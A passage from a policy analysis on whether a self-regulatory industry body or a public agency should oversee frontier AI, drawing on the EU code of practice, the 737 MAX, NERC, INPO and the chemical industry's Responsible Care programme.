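Model developers had better access than anyone else, because they attended workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs without the other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* treats this as part of a long campaign by large technology firms against rules for the most advanced models. Bengio and another chair, Nuria Oliver, defended the first draft as a chance to make developers follow some basic rules and reduce risks that they were uniquely placed to address.

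The final code, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The first draft had also listed large-scale discrimination. People who weren't in the workshops can't easily tell whether the companies had anything to do with its removal from the compulsory list. Meta refused to sign the code, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to it. If developers had controlled the drafting, Meta would probably have liked the result better. The arrangement gave companies a lot of influence without letting them write the code themselves, which makes it a more promising model for an AI standards body than JTC 21.

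### What experts say about American AI policy

Most of the evidence on capture in American AI policy comes from informed observers. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None of them then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

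Experts in 15 of the interviews mentioned agenda-setting, for example when companies promote their own safety practices as the natural starting point for regulation. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in ten, and the selective release of information in nine. One former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details because they know far more about them than officials do. Working groups spend most of their time on technical details, so this advantage would be greater there than in Congress.

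Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that rules would be too weak, or that there would be none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hurt competitors, the danger Gomez emphasises. None of them thought at the time that companies were trying to shape the structure of the regulator itself, but Google has since published a design for one.

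The sample was small and not random, and policy has changed a lot since early 2024. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reach a harsher conclusion in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, calling capture by AI companies and governments an emergency. They searched news articles about major AI events for 27 known patterns of corporate influence (University of Edinburgh, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*) and found 249 instances. The most common involved shaping public debate or evading and disputing existing laws. These instances suggest that companies are trying to influence policy in many ways. They don't show how often the attempts succeeded, so they can't establish capture in the stricter sense that Wei and colleagues use.

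### The FAA and the 737 MAX

A public agency can also end up relying on company staff. The Federal Aviation Administration, the model for Amodei's proposed AI regulator, has long had too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft. The law lets it delegate some of this work to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. Boeing employees certified much of the 737 MAX this way.

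The Boeing 737 MAX had a new system, MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically. In 2013, Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS outside the company as part of an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee whose job was to represent the FAA agreed, according to the House transportation committee's 2020 investigation. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful, and some FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it.

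MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by the House committee, 39 percent of respondents who did this work for the FAA reported undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

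Supporters of an SRO can fairly cite the Boeing case as evidence that a public regulator may not stay independent of the companies it regulates. An AI agency without enough engineers would face the same pressure to let developers test their own models and to accept the results. But the case doesn't justify giving companies a larger role, because engineers on an SRO's working groups would have divided loyalties, as the people who approved Boeing's work did. Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each employee who does delegated work and by making it illegal for managers to interfere with those employees.

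Groups other than frontier developers might also try to capture an AI agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the incomes of many established groups, including lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry. They could press a central regulator to restrict AI products that compete with them. The risk is serious for an agency with power over every use of AI, but much smaller for one that only checks whether models help people make weapons or attack computer networks. Gondwe sees such a narrow remit as a concession to Google, but it would also give other industries less reason to interfere.

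### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The evidence for a public majority on the board is weak. FINRA has one, and it did not prevent the failures over Madoff and Stanford. Nguyen and colleagues also warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' own interests gradually change and the board pays less attention to the public. The oversight board that replaced peer review among auditors is a better precedent, since the industry doesn't choose the board's members and audits seem to have improved. But that reform also gave the board its own inspectors, so it is unclear how much its membership contributed to the improvement.

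The evidence is strongest for independent technical staff. Auditing improved when outsiders replaced rival firms as inspectors, and Commission officials rejected ISO/IEC 42001 because they understood what was wrong with it. The 737 MAX shows the danger of a regulator having too few such people. The staff needn't be large. In February 2025 about a dozen EU officials reviewed all of JTC 21's draft standards and found problems with their structure, scope and level of detail. A dozen engineers would cost an American body about $12 million a year, based on Thomas's estimate of their pay, which is a small sum for companies of Google's size.

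Working groups could also publish dissents. In the earlier example, an academic in the group who thought that 1,000 hours of testing was feasible could explain why, giving the governors a reason to send the draft back. There is little direct evidence that publishing dissents works, and some objections would have to stay secret because they described how to misuse a model. Still, it would take little effort and would be a clear improvement on JTC 21, whose code of conduct forbids members to reveal who else took part or whom they work for without permission. A public record of who wrote each interpretation might also have stopped James and Hardin, who depended on nobody knowing that they had written theirs.

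Paying outsiders to take part does bring more of them into working groups. The EU gives annual grants averaging €1.37 million to a consumer organisation, €833,000 to an environmental one and €366,000 to the European trade union confederation for work on standards of all kinds. It also funds a small-business group. The Commission reports that their participation has grown with the funding. The small-business group now leads the JTC 21 working group that handles risk management, and the trade union confederation leads a smaller task group on inclusiveness.

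It is less clear that funded seats change the standards. The funded organisations have no vote, and one non-profit expert waited nine months for access to JTC 21's documents. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference in working groups, but they have an obvious reason to think so. An AI body could improve on the European arrangement by giving funded outsiders a vote and early access to drafts. It would also have to pay for people who can follow the technical argument, since a consumer advocate who can't judge a biological risk test may have little to add.

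Studies of people who move from regulators to industry have reached different conclusions. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to show future employers how good they were. The results may differ because a patent examiner can do a particular firm a favour, while an SEC lawyer gains by building a reputation for skill. Testers at an AI body would be closer to patent examiners, because they would judge the products of a handful of companies that might want to hire them. Moving jobs can also expose secrets, as in the KPMG leak, which involved people who had left the audit oversight board for KPMG or hoped to.

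A waiting period before testers could join a frontier developer would reduce these risks, but it would also make testing jobs less attractive, since about five companies offer much of the best-paid work in the field. Paying testers during the wait would help, but a year's wait could cost the body up to $1 million per departing tester. A more modest rule could bar testers from evaluating any company with which they were discussing a job, and from joining a company soon after approving one of its models. Wei and colleagues recommend stronger ethics rules on the jobs people take after leaving government, but they note that regulators also need people who know the industry well.

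## Whether an industry body would be faster than a public agency

Supporters of an SRO expect it to keep up with frontier AI better than a government agency could. Whether it would depends partly on the task, because an organisation could be quick at one and slow at another. Writing a rule that binds every developer can take years, testing a model takes weeks, and a newly discovered danger may need a response within days.

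### How long federal agencies take to write rules

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit arm, timed 16 rules that four agencies issued between January 2006 and May 2008. According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the rules took just over four years on average from the start of work to the final rule, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The SEC's four rules averaged just over a year, the Transportation Department's just over three years, the Environmental Protection Agency's five and a half, and the Food and Drug Administration's seven.

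The sample was small and doesn't represent all agencies. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a shorter average, about two and a half years for a rule with large economic effects, from a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen. That study started counting when a rule first appeared on the government's published agenda, and an agency may have been working on the rule before then.

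The SEC is a public agency, so its speed weakens the argument that an SRO would be faster. The SEC may have been faster partly because the White House's regulatory office reviewed the other three agencies' rules but not the SEC's. A 2025 executive order extended this review to independent agencies, so the SEC may have lost some of its advantage. Officials also told GAO that a deadline from Congress or a court can speed up a rule. For most of the 16 rules, preparing the proposal took at least as long as everything after its publication, including public comment.

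### Voluntary rules for the electricity grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is the SRO for the electricity grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises it. NERC was once an industry-only body, so its history bears on both proposals for AI. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), written by two FERC lawyers, recounts that history in detail.

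Utilities began writing voluntary operating guides together in 1962. After a large blackout in the Northeast in 1965, they formed NERC's predecessor, which relied on peer pressure and each utility's interest in having reliable neighbours. By the late 1990s, one of NERC's own panels and a government task force had concluded that voluntary rules would not be enough once utilities had to compete. NERC redesigned itself along the lines of the self-regulatory organisations that the SEC supervises and helped draft a law to make its standards compulsory. Its board approved the text in February 1999, but Congress passed none of the bills that included it.

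On 14 August 2003, more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada lost power, at a cost of roughly $10 billion. Trees had touched power lines, and operators lacked the tools and training to understand what was happening. Investigators found that companies' violations of NERC's standards had contributed directly to the blackout. Two years later, Congress enacted the legislation NERC had proposed almost word for word.

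FERC then needed only about 18 months to set up an oversight office, certify NERC and approve 83 compulsory standards. It could move this quickly because the industry had already written voluntary versions. This is good evidence that SAFA could prepare rules for Congress to adopt later. But NERC had asked for binding rules more than six years before it got them, and it took a disaster to persuade Congress.

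The compulsory standards may have worked. Companies still have occasional problems with trees, but none has caused a cascading blackout since. First and Faugust acknowledge that this could be "sheer luck".

### Why NERC's standards take so long

In 2007, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) estimated that it could write most standards within 12 months and complicated ones within 15. By 2010 the average time was 21.7 months. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had ordered more than 330 improvements to the first standards, and after three years NERC had dealt with only about 15 percent of them.

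FERC blamed part of the delay on voting. A NERC standard normally needs a two-thirds majority in a ballot that includes the companies that will have to obey it, and FERC complained that voters could block a standard it had ordered. FERC made NERC adopt a special procedure that lets NERC's board step in, and approved it in 2011, but NERC did not use it until 2024.

An industry's own priorities can delay a standard, as they did with cold weather. After freezing temperatures disrupted the grid in 2011, NERC began work on a standard for protecting power plants. It dropped the project after one of its committees ranked extreme weather as a low priority, and relied on guidelines and training instead. Cold spells hit the grid again in 2014 and 2018. In 2019, a third of the plant owners and operators who answered a survey still had no winter precautions. During the Texas freeze of February 2021,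 operators had to make the largest controlled power cuts in the United States up to then, and hundreds of people died. FERC approved the first mandatory cold-weather standards that August, ten years after the 2011 freeze.

Drafting those standards took only about eight months, but according to NERC (2022), the team had already spent about a year on the project's scope, in the face of considerable resistance. Across NERC projects, this preliminary stage took an average of about four months for those that began in 2016 and nine months for those that began in 2019. Some projects took six or seven years in total, though others took less than one.

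NERC changed its procedures in 2023 to save time. Eighteen months later, its *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation Regarding 2023 Revisions* (2025) to FERC reported no significant reduction in the total time it took to write a standard. Shorter comment periods saved 45 days across all projects combined. The industry committee that oversees the process also became more cautious. Among proposals recommended for the shorter form of consultation, the share it sent to the longer form rose from 19 percent before the changes to 83 percent afterwards.

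The board finally used its special procedure twice in about a year, when FERC's deadlines were approaching and companies had not agreed on the standards FERC had ordered. One of these standards, on how solar farms and similar plants behave during a grid disturbance, failed several ballots because companies disagreed about exemptions for existing equipment.

A task force that NERC's board set up in February 2025 concluded in its *Request for Feedback* (2025) that the process needed more radical change. The board accepted the task force's recommendations a year later. The recommendations include a faster route for urgent projects, but NERC was still consulting on the necessary rule changes in June 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*).

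An AI body should be able to avoid some of these delays. It would have perhaps five members instead of hundreds of utilities, and a developer can usually change software faster than a power company can rebuild a plant. Thomas and Hassabis also propose that a board adopt the rules without a member vote. But NERC's record shows that industry involvement does not reliably make rule-making faster. Companies know the technology, but they have reasons to delay rules that will cost them money.

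NERC's record also suggests that a supervisor can speed up an SRO as well as slow it down. NERC met FERC's November 2024 deadline for the solar standard despite the failed ballots, but it abandoned the first cold-weather project, which FERC had not ordered. The supervisor that Thomas proposes could also set deadlines, but SAFA would have no supervisor to do so.

### From a new danger to a binding rule

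Suppose testers discover on day 0 that the newest models can break into hospital equipment without human help. Policymakers want a rule requiring every frontier developer to test for this ability and block it. The table gives estimates of when such a rule would exist, assuming that an SRO or an industry-only body would need 120 days to draft the rule and get its board's approval.

| Who writes the rule | Time to write it | Time for outside approval | Rule exists |
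|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, at the average pace of GAO's 16 rules | Just over 4 years in total (sourced) | Included | After day 1,460 |
| Agency, at the SEC's pace in the same sample | Just over 1 year in total (sourced) | Included | After day 365 |
| Supervised SRO, at NERC's 2010 pace | 660 days (sourced) | About 60 days, as for the first cold-weather standards (sourced) | About day 720 |
| Supervised SRO, if approval takes as long as FINRA's day-trading rule did | 120 days (assumed) | 106 days (sourced) | Day 226 |
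| Supervised SRO, if the supervisor uses all the time the SEC generally has | 120 days (assumed) | 16 days to publish and 240 to decide (sourced) | Day 376 |
| Industry-only body | 120 days (assumed) | None | Day 120, for members only |

The industry-only body finishes first because nobody outside has to approve its work, but its rule would not bind a developer that refused to join. An SRO could be comfortably faster than most agencies if it worked like FINRA, but at NERC's pace it would be slower than the SEC. The 120 days allowed for drafting are a guess, and a difficult rule could take much longer. If drafting took a year, a supervised SRO would need until at least day 471.

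Developers might not have to comply immediately, either. Brokers got about 18 months to phase in the day-trading rule. NERC proposed giving owners of existing power plants 60 months to add protection against freezing, and FERC told it to shorten the period.

Even day 226 is late for the AI industry. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a rule that named a particular test could be out of date before it took effect. A better binding rule would state what developers must prevent and leave the details of the test to a document that technical staff could update in days. Thomas's proposal to let minor changes take effect immediately would allow this, and Congress could let an agency do the same.

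### Whether 30 days is enough to test a model

Government is currently ahead in testing. CAISI has agreements to evaluate models from five developers, while SAFA's founders haven't decided whether it should test models at all. In the Washington Examiner, Hoefer quotes CAISI as saying the work requires "large-scale, quick-turnaround, high-signal evaluations". He accepts that government can build real technical capacity but points out that AI companies recruit on market terms.

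The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, about a fifth of Thomas's $1 million benchmark for a very good AI engineer. Some people will accept less for public service or for access to classified work, but a testing office can't count on finding enough of them. A government can at least start quickly. Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023 and that November turned the taskforce into a testing institute, now called the AI Security Institute. But the institute can't stop a company from releasing a model, so its quick creation is weak evidence of how quickly a country could create a regulator.

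Both Hassabis's plan and the June executive order allow up to 30 days for testing before release. If a review required 1,000 hours of expert attempts to break a model's safeguards, ten testers working eight hours a day would finish in 12.5 working days. A 30-day period has about 21 working days, so eight or nine would remain for the developer to fix any problems and for the testers to check the result. A fix that took ten working days would run past the 30 days.

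Twenty testers could finish the same work in just over six days, leaving time for the fix and almost a week of retesting. The extra ten would cost about $10 million a year at Thomas's estimate. But more staff can't shorten every test. A study of whether a model helps beginners carry out dangerous laboratory procedures might take volunteers weeks, however many evaluators watched them.

Thirty days is therefore probably enough for a well-staffed body to repeat established tests and look for obvious weaknesses, but probably not enough to investigate an unfamiliar danger, correct a serious fault and test the model again. OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra more than a month after shelving it.

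Earlier access would help more than a slightly longer deadline. Testers who worked with unfinished versions could prepare the slow experiments in advance and use the last 30 days to check what had changed. But developers would have to share sensitive information sooner, and a late round of training could make some earlier results irrelevant. A useful rule would let the tester extend the review for a stated reason, up to a fixed limit.

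The body would also need enough staff to run several reviews at once. If five developers each released a major model every two months, it would have to complete 30 reviews a year. If each review took 30 days and ten testers, two or three would be under way on an average day, requiring about 25 testers. Rivals often release models close together, and five simultaneous reviews would require 50. An agency and an SRO would face the same workload, so the one with more staff would probably be faster.

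### Responding before there is a rule

Some dangers require a faster response than a rule or a 30-day review allows. If someone discovers a way to make several companies' models help with cyberattacks, the companies' engineers need to know at once. An industry body has an advantage here because members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange information about jailbreaks and security flaws. Engineers could fix a problem the day after a warning, without anyone writing a standard.

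This works only if every affected company wants to act. When one refuses, an organisation needs the power to compel it. Officials were able to restrict Anthropic's models quickly in June because export controls already gave them that power.

A new regulator of either kind could respond as quickly if Congress gave it a suitable emergency power beforehand and the regulator was willing to use it. Since 2023, NERC's board has been able to order work on a standard for an urgent danger without waiting for FERC, but by May 2025 it had never done so.

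### What faster rules would cost

NERC's new process for developing standards will replace a large pool of voters with a group of around 24, according to Curry's *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?* Experts will also have less time to review drafts. Some utilities fear that NERC will adopt weaker standards that it then has to revise, which could use up the time it saved.

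Consumers may find it even harder to take part. NERC reports that the two voting groups for electricity users have chronically lacked members, even under the slower system. An AI body would probably have the same problem, because a developer can assign an engineer to read a draft overnight, while a patients' group may need weeks to find someone who understands it.

Cutting public comment would save little time. If the 226 days in the example included a 30-day comment period, removing it would shorten the process by 13 percent. NERC's savings were also small, at 45 days across all its projects. A body that wants to move faster would do better to shorten the stage before drafting, when people argue about whether they need a rule.

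Letting company engineers draft the rules could save more time because they already know how the models work, but it would also give them influence over the wording, which makes capture easier. Independent staff could reduce this trade-off by studying models continuously instead of starting from nothing when a danger appears, though the body would have to pay them even when it had no urgent rule to write.

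Another option is to adopt an imperfect rule quickly and improve it later. FERC did this with NERC's first standards, approving 83 and ordering changes to 56 of them. The public got some protection while the work continued, but the changes came slowly, which shows how easily a temporary compromise can last. An expiry date might prevent this for AI rules, provided the old rule stayed in force if members refused to agree on a replacement. Otherwise, companies that disliked the rule could get rid of it by stalling.

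### Whether Congress could make an agency as fast

Congress could give an agency most of what makes an SRO fast. Agencies can already skip the proposal stage in certain circumstances to issue a rule sooner, according to a GAO review. A statute could allow this for urgent AI dangers and require the agency to take comments afterwards.

Suppose such an agency had technical staff as good as an SRO's and also took 120 days to draft the hospital rule. If it allowed 30 days for comment and took 60 to answer the comments and finish the text, it would adopt the rule on day 210, 16 days sooner than under the faster version of the supervised SRO. These figures are all assumptions, but the comparison shows that an SRO isn't inherently faster, because it needs a supervisor's approval while an agency can adopt its own rule.

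Thomas doubts that Congress would grant an agency these freedoms. Without them, the agency might take about as long as the four-year average to write a rule. An SRO would then have a large advantage in pay and probably a smaller one in writing rules. To keep its advantage in writing rules, it would need a supervisor that set deadlines and a procedure that didn't let members vote down their own obligations. NERC had neither when it was an industry-only body, and its members' voluntary standards did not prevent the 2003 blackout.

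## Whether an industry will police harms that fall on outsiders

Externalised harm is damage to people who are neither part of a firm nor its customers. It is harder for an industry to police than the misconduct FINRA mostly deals with, because investors who learn that a broker has cheated them can at least take their money elsewhere. Most of the 50 million people who lost power in the 2003 blackout were not customers of the Ohio utility where it began. Similarly, if a frontier model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims would never have used the model.

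### A safeguard the industry would reject

As an illustration, suppose a developer can buy a safeguard for $200 million that cuts the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost the developer $1 billion, its rivals $3 billion and everyone else $96 billion. The safeguard's expected saving is therefore $10 million for the developer, $30 million for its rivals and $960 million for everyone else.

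| Whose losses count | Loss in an accident | Expected saving | Worth $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's | $1 billion | $10 million | No |
| The whole industry's | $4 billion | $40 million | No |
| Everyone's | $100 billion | $1 billion | Yes, five times over |
| The industry's, if it must pay a sixth of outsiders' losses | $20 billion | $200 million | Breaks even |
| The industry's, if an accident shuts down every developer | $20 billion | $200 million | Breaks even |

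An industry body that cared only about its members would do a little better than a developer acting alone. The developer would spend up to $10 million on this reduction in risk and the body would make it spend up to $40 million, but society would want it to spend up to $1 billion.

Two changes could make the safeguard worthwhile for the industry. The first is to make developers liable for part of outsiders' losses. If the industry had to pay a sixth of those losses, or $16 billion, an accident would cost it $20 billion in all, enough to justify the safeguard. A developer acting alone would ignore its rivals' losses, so it would buy the safeguard voluntarily only if it owed about a fifth of outsiders' losses, or $19 billion.

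The second is a loss that spreads across the industry, for example because the government shuts down every frontier developer after one of them has an accident. If that raised the industry's total loss to $20 billion, an industry body would want the safeguard. But a developer that bore a fifth of the loss would expect to save only $40 million, so it would still refuse to adopt the safeguard unless the body could compel it. Liability can persuade a developer directly, but fear of a general shutdown would lead it to adopt the safeguard only if an industry organisation had some power over its members.

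The example leaves out some things that favour self-regulation. If every developer had to buy the safeguard, they could all raise prices, and the industry would lose nothing if customers paid $160 million of the cost. Executives may also care about strangers' welfare in itself, but that concern would have to outweigh a large net cost, since the safeguard costs the industry five times what it saves.

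### Why a self-regulator investigates too little

A self-regulator may also be too lenient when the victims are its members' own customers. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) presents a mathematical model of an SRO that enforces rules against fraud and aims to make its members as well off as possible.

In the model, a customer gives money to an agent to invest. The customer can't see how well the investment does, so a dishonest agent can report a bad result and keep the difference. The SRO can find out the truth at some cost. It decides in advance how often to investigate and how heavily to punish cheating, and then the agents compete for customers.

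*Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) describes two ways a customer can keep an agent honest. The cheaper way is to rely on the threat of punishment, which works only if the SRO investigates often enough. Otherwise the customer has to promise the agent a large enough share of any good result that reporting it honestly pays better than stealing. An SRO that rarely investigates pushes customers towards the more expensive method, and its members collect higher fees.

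The agents in this model end up behaving honestly, so lax enforcement leads to higher fees, and counting frauds would not reveal the problem. *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2000), an earlier version, showed that if agents don't mind risk, controlling enforcement is as profitable for them as acting together as a monopoly. Cheaper investigations might even lead the SRO to investigate less.

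The SRO's decision changes when the government can also investigate. The government sees how often the SRO investigates, then adds its own investigations if it thinks customers need them. Government investigations cost more than the SRO's, and customers pay for them, which drives some customers away. To avoid this, the SRO investigates just often enough that the government has no reason to step in.

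Van Koten and Ortmann modelled this as a game scored in points. In their main version, a government investigation costs four times as much as one by the SRO. An SRO left alone investigates 32 percent of reported bad results, which gives its members 17 points and customers 7. Once the government can act, it responds to an SRO that stays at 32 percent by investigating another 32 percent, and the members' score falls to 10. The members do better if the SRO investigates 67 percent, because the government then does nothing and they get 11 points, while customers get 13. People who played the two roles in a laboratory behaved much as the model predicted.

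This didn't work in two of the eight versions that Van Koten and Ortmann calculated. In those two, the SRO did better by keeping its own rate low and letting the government add to it. Players could choose among only three rates, so allowing rates in between might have removed one or both exceptions.

The model supports Thomas's view that a supervisor should be able to act when the SRO doesn't. It also implies that the SRO will be only as strict as the government would have been. If the supervisor of an AI SRO had few staff or little interest in enforcement, the SRO could satisfy it with little effort. SAFA would have no supervisor, though the prospect of legislation might have some of the same effect as one.

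An SRO's incentives are worse when harm falls on outsiders than they are in DeMarzo and colleagues' model. Customers in the model can leave, so an SRO that investigates too rarely loses its members some business, but outsiders have no business to withdraw. The threat of government regulation could still help them. Suppose officials would otherwise impose a clumsier, $300 million version of the $200 million safeguard. The industry would then save $100 million by adopting its own version first, even though it gained little from the extra safety.

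### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told other utility executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, think McCarthy was right, because there are other ways to generate electricity and the public could reject nuclear power after another accident. Several European countries decided to abandon nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011.

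After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission urged the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees, who drew on well over a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), judged that safety practices had been appalling before the accident and that INPO became a powerful force for improving them.

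INPO had no legal authority over the utilities and issued no regulations. It evaluated each plant about once every 17 months against standards that were broader and more demanding than the government's, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). Its teams included people on loan from other plants, who knew from their own work where to look. INPO presented its findings to the plant's chief executive and gave the plant a numerical grade. James Ellis, who later ran INPO, lists pressure from the rest of the industry and the effect on insurance rates among the reasons companies took the evaluations seriously.

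Insurance also gave utilities a direct interest in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute to the compensation, up to a combined limit of roughly $16 billion. Jack Devanney, a harsh critic of the government's nuclear inspectors, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured (Devanney). If he is right, utilities had little choice but to join INPO, even though membership was formally voluntary.

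The nuclear industry also had a powerful public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, keeps inspectors at the plants and can fine their owners. It had about 4,000 staff and an annual budget of $1 billion when Taylor and Wolak wrote. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) borrow Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO had by then twice shown its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

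GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports and check that the utility had disclosed any serious problem, but they couldn't keep the reports or base regulatory action on them. The confidentiality probably made plant staff more candid with INPO, but it also left the public uninformed. In about a dozen cases over two years, the NRC didn't publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that it publish such notices anyway.

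No American nuclear plant has had a major accident since Three Mile Island. Plants have also become much more reliable. In the early 1970s they produced less than half the electricity they would have at constant full power, and by 2010 almost 91 percent.

It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. The NRC regulated the plants throughout, and every utility belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members for comparison. Utilities also had less reason to skimp on safety than most companies, because regulators controlled their revenues, which limited what they could gain by taking risks. Rees's interviews are good evidence that people in the industry thought INPO mattered, but they are not enough to separate INPO's effect from the NRC's.

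INPO's success has sometimes encouraged people to extend self-regulation. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the White House commission considered recommending a similar body for oil drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said the body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). In 2017 the nuclear industry went further and proposed replacing the NRC's engineering inspections with the companies' own assessments, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary* (2017). That would have removed part of the public oversight under which INPO had succeeded.

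### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people didn't distinguish between its companies. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join.

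Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, plant safety and dealings with neighbours. Companies had to work on reducing waste, but the programme didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

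King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. American factories have had to report their toxic chemical emissions to the government since 1987, so King and Lenox could follow 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms until 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some comparisons they improved more slowly. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members' emissions might have concluded that the programme was working.

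Companies chose whether to join the programme, which complicates this comparison. If firms with old, dirty factories joined because they expected trouble, their slow progress might reflect their factories rather than the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for this using data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001.

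Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons to join Responsible Care that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical facing local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Because Dow has to do the cleanup anyway, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company. A Dow plant in Louisiana then becomes a member for reasons that don't directly affect its own pollution, and the researchers can compare it with similar plants outside the programme.

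Membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. The method assumes that a company like Dow doesn't use what it learns at its plants in New Jersey to clean up its plants in Louisiana. If it does, the comparison makes Responsible Care look better than it was, so this is unlikely to explain the increase.

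King and Lenox suggest that membership could make pollution worse because a respected label can hide a company's poor performance. Outsiders who can't tell good members from bad ones may put less pressure on all of them, and a company can point to its membership if someone accuses it of negligence.

The programme may have done better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 chemical plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimate that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 percent.

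That estimate is probably too high. Member plants had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The estimate implies that members would have had 4.31 if they had not joined, nearly four times the rate at other plants. A simpler method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the reduction at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That is still a worthwhile improvement, which the researchers value at $180 million a year.

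Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's explanation for the difference between accidents and pollution, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, fits the worked example well. They point out that an accident damages the company's own property and raises its insurance and liability costs, and that managers can prevent some accidents just by paying more attention. Reducing pollution often requires expensive equipment, and several of the chemicals were unregulated, so the benefits went mainly to the neighbours.

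Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed small effects, but their results are discouraging for the procedural audits in Google's FARO plan, because an auditor can confirm that a company has a programme for reducing a risk even if the programme doesn't reduce it.

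### When companies keep their promises to police themselves

Some companies follow through on promises to regulate themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out when such promises led to better compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and much less likely to if they had a poor record of obeying the law.

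Facilities also did better when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. This does not necessarily contradict the DeMarzo model, in which a threat makes the SRO stricter. Frequent inspections of a whole industry are different from a threat against one company, which may promise reform just to end a dispute. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

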